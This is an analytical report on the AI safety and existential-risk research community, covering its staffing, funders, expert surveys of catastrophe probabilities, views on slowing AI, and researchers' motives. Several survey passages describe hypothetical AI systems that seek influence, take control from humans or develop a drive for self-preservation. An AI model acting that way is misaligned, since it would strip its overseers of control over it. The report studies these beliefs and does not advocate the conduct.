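Governments entered the field late but soon became large employers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both date from 2023, and the European AI Office opened in 2024. Together they account for 135 of the full-time equivalents on McAleese's list. Their staff can often ask companies for information that an academic could not get, but a change of government can alter what they work on.

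People also moved into AI safety from work on other problems. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) summarises more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, at two conferences around the end of February 2024. The participants described a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly from newcomers after the subject became prominent and partly from existing organisations that shifted their effort. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research group known for work on several of effective altruism's causes, was starting an AI policy think tank. These were private impressions from people in one network, and they didn't estimate the size of the shift.

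The large AI companies have attracted many safety researchers, some of whom have left in public disagreement. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior figures had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. These resignations show that some people in these jobs came to disagree strongly with their employers about safety, but they can't show whether the companies are losing safety staff overall, because resignations get far more publicity than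 new appointments.

Non-profits are now trying to recruit from AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that many staff at the leading AI developers could do more good by starting their own projects, and announces a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders. The foundation has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Because one career can include companies, government and non-profits, researchers' current affiliations are weak evidence of where they learned their approach to the subject.

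### What backgrounds do they have?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran the best-known survey of people's backgrounds between September and November 2020. It surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in problems that its longtermist staff considered a high priority, such as AI safety, biosecurity and building up the effective altruism community. The foundation wanted to know how such people had entered the field, so that it could make better grants to support them and recruit more.

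Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each area to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good. It invited 242 people and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Of those invited, 217 (about 90 per cent) replied, so the people who declined can't have changed the results much. The choice of whom to invite had a much larger effect, because the foundation looked mainly for people who had become promising since mid-2017 and who already knew effective altruist ideas or had ties to the community.

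Of those who replied, 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68 per cent had studied science, engineering or mathematics. Sixty-one per cent had studied at one of fifteen leading universities, as undergraduates or graduates. Forty-four per cent had been undergraduates at one of them, about three times the share in a much larger 2019 survey of effective altruists. People at famous universities may be more likely to take up this work, but they are also more likely to know a well-connected adviser, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Oxford's share was also partly due to the jobs there, because two of the main research institutes were in the city.

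Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what these people credited for their involvement. When the survey asked about 34 organisations, writings and groups, organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 per cent, and meetup groups and online forums 10 to 20 per cent. Another question let people credit conversations with specific individuals, and those conversations received about 30 per cent, more than all the books and articles. Several influences did well on every measure, including 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer.

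University groups mattered far more than other local groups. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent of the credit given to all local groups. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. Most of the influences they described probably occurred between 2015 and 2018, long before the recent growth of AI safety.

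Rose warns that the survey mainly covers success stories. It includes hardly anyone whom the same organisations or ideas had put off. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about. More importantly, the survey can't show how much of the field came through effective altruism, because familiarity with the movement helped people get invited. An expert on bioweapons treaties who had never heard of it would probably not have been invited. The questions about influence also asked what had helped people to do good, not why they cared about existential risk.

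### Who pays for the work?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they join). It committed $351 million in 2025, and slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. Its commitments for 2026 are expected to total more than $1 billion, but some of that money will be spent over several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years.

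The foundation gives much less to biosecurity, though that funding has also grown quickly, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. AI received between five and six times as much in both 2024 and 2025.

Nuclear risk receives far less from philanthropists than AI safety does. In early 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field after more than 40 years. It estimated that it had provided about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Its departure cut total philanthropic funding from about $50 million a year to $30 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. Other donors have replaced some of the money. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports research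 on arms control after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders, held its second call for proposals in May 2026.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor. He also co-founded the Cambridge centre and was an early investor in Anthropic. Even so, Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Governments fund their own institutes and most of the wider work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. AI companies pay their own safety staff, so much of the research on whether their products are dangerous depends on those companies' budgets.

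### Does dependence on a few funders affect what people study?

A dominant funder can influence a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Researchers may choose questions they expect the funder to like, and new organisations may copy the ones that already receive grants. People may also avoid criticising the funder, its donors or the ideas behind its grants. If the funder misjudges which risks matter most, few others may be able to pay for the work it has overlooked.

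Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide were AI safety grantmakers in spring 2026, and many had entered the job early in their careers. Foundations often prefer to train a young person who shares their aims because experienced people with the same aims are rare and usually more useful in research. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator, which helps the foundation act quickly. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety 12 days after first speaking with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

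There is good evidence that funders influence which questions people study, since Coefficient Giving openly tries to do this. It helps create organisations it thinks should exist and encourages existing ones to propose larger plans. One of its teams works on what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. It also declines to fund some whole categories of projects, which may struggle to find money elsewhere. MacArthur's withdrawal had an even clearer effect. Funding for the study of nuclear war fell by 40 per cent, although the danger had not fallen by that much, and specialists with decades of experience in nuclear policy were left looking for work.

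Evidence that dependence on funders discourages criticism is weaker. After publishing their 2021 critique of existential risk research, Cremer and Kemp reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that they might lose funding if they criticised leading effective altruists. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Fear can keep people quiet even when a funder would have tolerated the criticism, but these conversations don't show how many researchers have changed or abandoned a project.

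It is also hard to say how much of the emphasis on AI comes from funders. AI was already the largest subject in the academic literature before Open Philanthropy's recent increases in funding, but the foundation had been making large grants for years by then, so the increases don't account for all of its influence. Grantmakers and researchers have also read many of the same books, belonged to the same networks and seen AI improve very quickly, so they could have reached the same priorities independently. The best test would be to compare what researchers studied after narrowly winning or narrowly missing a grant, but the field has no published comparison of this kind.

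The field may soon have a wider range of donors. Coefficient Giving has been preparing for an influx of philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. Some of it may come from people who own shares in Anthropic. Large donations from them would make the field less dependent on one foundation, but would also tie more of the field's income to the share price of a company whose systems many researchers in the field study.

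## How likely do they think catastrophe is, and what do they want done?

Leaders in existential risk work typically see about a one in four chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future this century. AI researchers in general give lower figures, most often around 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe of that kind, and only about 3 per cent of them name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Yet about three quarters of the AI experts in another survey said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These findings can all be true because the surveys asked different people different questions.

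### The 2026 summit survey

The most recent survey of specialists comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers sent attendees a questionnaire in February 2026, before the event. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. The mean is well above the median because nine people said 70 per cent or more.

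Some of this spread comes from the word "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent, but saw a significant chance of a permanent loss of power that might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it, even with no present-day humans around. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives now. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would exclude a future in which AI systems ran the world and humanity's prospects remained good. The 25 per cent is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk, and it doesn't quite match existential catastrophe either. It also covers every cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of disasters that follow from new technology, such as nuclear war.

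The organisers also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers chose to use it. The median respondent thought there would be an even chance of AGI by 2033. Answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. At least an even chance was expected by 2030 among 22 per cent of respondents, and by 2035 among 73 per cent. The median date for a one in four chance was 2030, among the 48 people who answered that question. Several respondents said they had chosen later dates, in one case by one to three years, because the definition included manual jobs and they expected robots to lag behind software.

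Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates.

### Where do they want more effort?

The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of this work. Better futures work, which aims to make the future go better if humanity survives, scored +0.51.

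Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing the wrong goals take control (a score of −0.14). This is surprising, because it is the danger most people associate with AI safety. But the score would have been about zero if eight of the 59 respondents had answered one step higher. Those who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less.

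Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could still want the next grant to go elsewhere if that problem already gets most of the attention. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. The question could also be read in two ways. Some may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, and others may have felt free to ask for more of everything.

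When the organisers asked which areas of work should receive significantly more resources, 58 people chose up to three from a list of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people. This fits the memos attendees wrote for the summit, in which they broadly agreed that voluntary safety commitments by AI companies must be backed by stronger governance and independent oversight.

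Another point of agreement in the memos was that the field has a greater shortage of talent than of money. One respondent thought that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations. Another would have made slowing or pausing AI development a separate category and rated it "much more".

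Attendees disagreed about how well efforts to align AI systems are going. Some thought developers had already reduced many of the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether to rely on AI systems for much of the alignment research. Supporters considered this workable, but sceptics asked how it differs from building superintelligence and hoping for the best.

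### Did the invitations favour one school of thought?

After the results came out, a critic from within the field objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. The critic associated these views with effective altruism and with two shared offices, in Berkeley and Oxford, where many of its organisations have worked. The critic guessed that this group accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members had written memos calling for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put these on the reading list. If attendees then recommended the same thing in a survey, their answers might reflect little more than who was invited and what they were given to read.

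One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with such views, but thought the critic had overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want were very popular, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer votes. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before they read any memos or saw the full agenda, although the organiser did not have complete data on this.

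The reply deals fairly well with the reading list, but not with the invitations. If the organisers invited people who already shared priorities, they would give similar answers whatever they read beforehand. Another commenter listed five groups that think differently, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its allies, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

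Selection probably affected the priorities more than the spread of risk estimates, which ran from 5 to 95 per cent and show little sign of a shared view on how dangerous the situation is. It probably did raise the overall level of the estimates, because people who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe rarely make a career of preventing one, as the organisers warned. The survey is good evidence of what this influential network thinks, and the network's priorities matter because its members run organisations and advise funders. It is weak evidence of what most people in AI safety think, and weaker still for biosecurity or nuclear policy.

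### Earlier surveys of specialists

In the Future of Humanity Institute's informal poll at its 2008 conference, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. The median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5 per cent, the same as for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. Few people in the field now talk about nanotechnology as a danger comparable to AI.

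Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran a much more detailed survey in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10 per cent overall and 5 per cent within the next 50 years. The mean estimates were 23 and 12 per cent respectively.

The main aim was to learn how such a catastrophe might happen. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused one, and then divide the probability between five scenarios and a catch-all category:

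- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, push humans aside once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
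- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for other scenarios. The medians were close because respondents favoured different scenarios, and hardly any of them thought all the scenarios were about equally likely. Nearly everyone (96 per cent) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 per cent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale where 0 meant answering at random and 6 meant being as certain as one would be about the odds on a fair die.

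Sixty-nine per cent of researchers thought the scenario of a single dominant AI was less likely than they had when they entered the field, perhaps because other kinds of catastrophe now seemed likely to come first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made this scenario famous, and researchers had studied it far more than the others.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Both questions were about how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20 per cent for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30 per cent for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

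The median probability in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2020 survey was only a third as high as in Bensinger's. This is puzzling because their survey covered catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse as well as from AI systems going wrong, which should have made the estimates higher. The two surveys were also only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations.

Differences between the samples explain part of the gap. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation worked at his own institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Staff there are known for pessimism, and their median answer to the question about unintended AI behaviour was 70 per cent. But the median is still 26 per cent after excluding them and everyone who gave no affiliation.

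The answer format may also have affected people's estimates. Bensinger let respondents enter any number. The earlier survey offered a menu that started at 0.0001 per cent and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90 per cent, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

Bensinger's survey also set no threshold for "drastically less," so some respondents may have been estimating a much less extreme outcome than others. Bensinger would have included the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while Toby Ord counts a catastrophe as existential only if most of it is gone.

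### What do AI researchers in general think?

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the latest published wave, from October 2023. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) took part. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question about extinction to see how much the wording mattered.

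| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

These answers are logically inconsistent. If humans die out because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet the median for loss of control is twice the median for AI advances. The difference is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median for AI advances was 5 per cent, but 47 per cent of the sample gave at least 10 per cent. For loss of control, 51 per cent did, just enough to raise the median to 10 per cent.

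In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that 68 per cent of these researchers thought AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was more likely to have good effects than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half of respondents to another question thought public concern about future AI risks was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

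Some researchers object to the questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. He declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high, but we can't tell from one refusal how common this was.

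There is good evidence that a question's format can greatly affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers' answers would probably not fall so far, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

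The 2023 medians for AI advances and loss of control were the same as in 2022. AI has improved greatly since 2023, but no later wave has been published to show whether opinions have changed. In July 2025, replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. In January 2026, the AI Impacts blog's list of posts still did not include them.

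In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher made headlines by saying there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans. The researcher spoke out after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). But 38 per cent of the AI authors in the 2023 survey had already given at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His claim is stronger than most survey respondents' in 2023, because it concerns timing as well as probability.

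A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. It asked what worried them most about AI and deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent, and the share was about the same in universities and in industry.

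Karanam concludes that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, and the answers support this. The article's subtitle suggests that they aren't concerned about it, which the answers can't show. Respondents had to name their greatest worry, so the results don't count anyone who ranked extinction second.

The categories also separate some closely related fears. Another 4 per cent of the answers were about aligning or controlling AI, and 1 per cent were about humans losing their agency. Because an answer could fall into more than one category, these three together make up at most 8.4 per cent of the total. Some of the worries about malicious use may have been about engineered pandemics, but few respondents gave details. Even on a generous reading, catastrophe was the main worry of a small minority.

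Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 per cent that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that the risks are overstated.

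Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Respondents also rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. However, only about 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

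The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Most respondents (63 per cent) had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. Field infers that explaining such concepts would help. It might, but people who already find AI frightening are also more likely to read about AI safety, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

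### Forecasters and specialists

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, estimated, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38 per cent for the 88 superforecasters, 3 per cent for the AI experts, 2 per cent for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 per cent for 15 general experts on existential risk. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers from superforecasters and the specialists in particular risks ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

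The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their scepticism seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Specialists know more about the mechanisms, but they also chose to work on dangers that worried them. The tournament did not settle which group was closer to the truth.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely it is that, by 2100, there will be an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid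 enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

An expert who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the overall chance at 6 per cent. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15 per cent and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the risk to AI. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70 per cent against 62 per cent, to a far smaller disaster in which AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

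### Why do the results look contradictory?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing estimates of different events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 10% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment due to AI advances | 5% |
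| Tournament's existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dying in an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

The summit attendees and the tournament's existential risk experts are similar kinds of people, but the summit median is about five times the tournament median. The tournament question covered only AI and excluded disempowerment, which makes a large difference. One AI safety researcher who commented on the summit results put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent, and mostly accepted a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, those estimates imply a chance of extinction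 from AI takeover of around 9 per cent, so the same researcher could be cited for either figure, depending on the question.

Answers to questions that don't ask for a probability are even harder to compare. A hypothetical researcher might believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to fill elections with misinformation. Asked for one greatest worry, the researcher says misinformation, because it is already happening. The researcher also agrees that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, since a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. After reading headlines which imply that doom is likely, the same researcher might agree that the risks are overstated. These answers are consistent, but a journalist could use them to report either that AI researchers fear extinction or that they don't.

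The groups still disagree, even when asked nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from one AI Impacts had asked published AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. Small changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are also likely to be worried about it already. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group of volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals. Three quarters of the group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance.

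### Should AI development slow down?

In 2023, published AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Field found that most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the University College London survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

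Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This result isn't directly comparable with the 35 per cent from 2023, because a researcher might want to hold back a few leading companies and still welcome faster progress in the rest of AI.

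One reason for the concern is that AI systems may come to improve their successors with little human help. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The same worry led more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies to sign a statement in July 2026. They called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

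The statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic published in full, warns that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It calls for the means to slow down later, so people who oppose a slowdown now could sign it. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agree, since employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

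## Do they do this work for the sake of the far future?

Some do, but nobody knows how many. In one small study, most people who called existential risk their most important cause thought that losing humanity's future would be worse than losing billions of lives. But in effective altruism as a whole, far more people want to prioritise AI risk than believe that the far future matters most. No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of people who work on catastrophic risks why they do it.

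### Four motives for the same job

A researcher who develops early warning systems for engineered pandemics might want to save people alive now. A colleague might do the same job to protect future generations. Someone else might hope humanity will have a very large and good future, perhaps with trillions of happy lives, and want to keep that possible. Another might find the science fascinating, or have taken the best job on offer. Most people probably have more than one of these motives.

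Researchers' motives matter when money is short because they affect which projects take priority. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst imaginable pandemic would do almost nothing for most people alive today, but it might save humanity's whole future. A large stock of masks might save millions of lives in a lesser pandemic that would not have caused human extinction.

Wanting to protect future generations also differs from wanting to make sure that they exist. Extinction would leave no later generations to suffer from it, so someone who cares about whoever will be alive in 2300 may worry most about leaving them a ruined world. The possibility that future people will never be born may worry someone most if they hope for a very large future.

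A survey could separate these motives by asking people to choose which of three imaginary dangers to work on, all equally likely and equally easy to prevent. The first is a plague that would kill half of the people now alive, but humanity would recover within a century. The second is a slow poison in the soil that would make everyone born after 2200 ill, without changing how many people were born. The third is a virus that would make everyone infertile, so humanity would die out after the people now alive had lived out their normal lives.

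| Main motive | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Saving people now alive | The plague |
| Protecting future generations | The soil poison |
| Realising a very large and good future | The infertility virus |
| Interest or career | Whichever offers the best problems, colleagues or pay |

Some answers would still be ambiguous. A person might choose the infertility virus because a world without children would be miserable for those left in it, so a good survey would also include a question about reasons. To find out whether people are motivated by interest or career, it might be better to ask what they would do if the danger disappeared. Someone who wanted to save lives would look for another threat, while someone who loved virology would probably stay in the field.

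People's estimates of the risk don't show why they work on it. The typical attendee at the 2026 summit thought the danger was so great and so near that someone who shared that view could be working to save their own children. Some writers also argue that protecting people alive today is enough to justify the work.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Derek Parfit's thought experiment about extinction can serve as a partial test of motives. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned it into an experiment with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

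Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Most gave the expected ranking, with no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked only these people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying.

Of today's roughly 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill the other 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore see a greater difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one than between the smaller one and extinction. Parfit gave the opposite answer, which requires putting great weight on something that only extinction would destroy, such as all future generations. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

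The researchers also tested four other versions of the scenario on members of the public. This table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause was existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
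| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions tested whether people were focusing on the immediate deaths and suffering. If so, they should find extinction uniquely bad more often when the victims were animals or when nobody died. British participants did so in both versions. In the American sample, the sterility version made a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

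Participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing most of its people, but would have none if it went extinct. In the British sample, this alone doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently not been thinking about later generations before they read the reminder.

In the utopia version, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. If 80 per cent of people died, the survivors would recover and then reach the same utopia. Most members of the public now agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues conclude that how bad people think extinction would be depends partly on how good they expect the future to be.

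People given the utopia version were also told that humanity would recover. The control group had to guess, and the reminder presented recovery only as a possibility. Someone who expected civilisation never to recover from 6.4 billion deaths could reasonably think that near-extinction was almost as bad as extinction. So part of the increase from 50 to 77 per cent may come from certainty about recovery rather than from the prospect of a wonderful future.

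People can also want extinction prevented without agreeing with Parfit. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 6.0 on how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, and 5.4 on whether funding this work was more important than funding areas such as education and health care. But they were close to neutral (4.5) on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, a belief behind many arguments for a very large future.

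### Who were the 28 people?

To find people devoted to preventing extinction, Schubert and colleagues advertised in the Effective Altruism Newsletter and in social media groups about reducing existential risk. They recruited 196 people but kept only the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause. Twelve of these failed an attention check. The remaining 71 had an average age of about 30, and 14 per cent were women.

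Thirty-one of them saw the control version, and 28 of those gave the expected ranking. Of the 28, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. In the utopia version, 35 out of 37 did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the public, most of these people found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded of the future or told that it would be good.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction to be uniquely bad "may be a key motivator" for people who devote themselves to preventing it. That is plausible for many of these participants, whose answers differ from the public's by far more than chance would explain. But they may also have learned this view after joining a community in which Parfit's argument is well known. Some had probably seen the thought experiment before and knew which answer their community favours.

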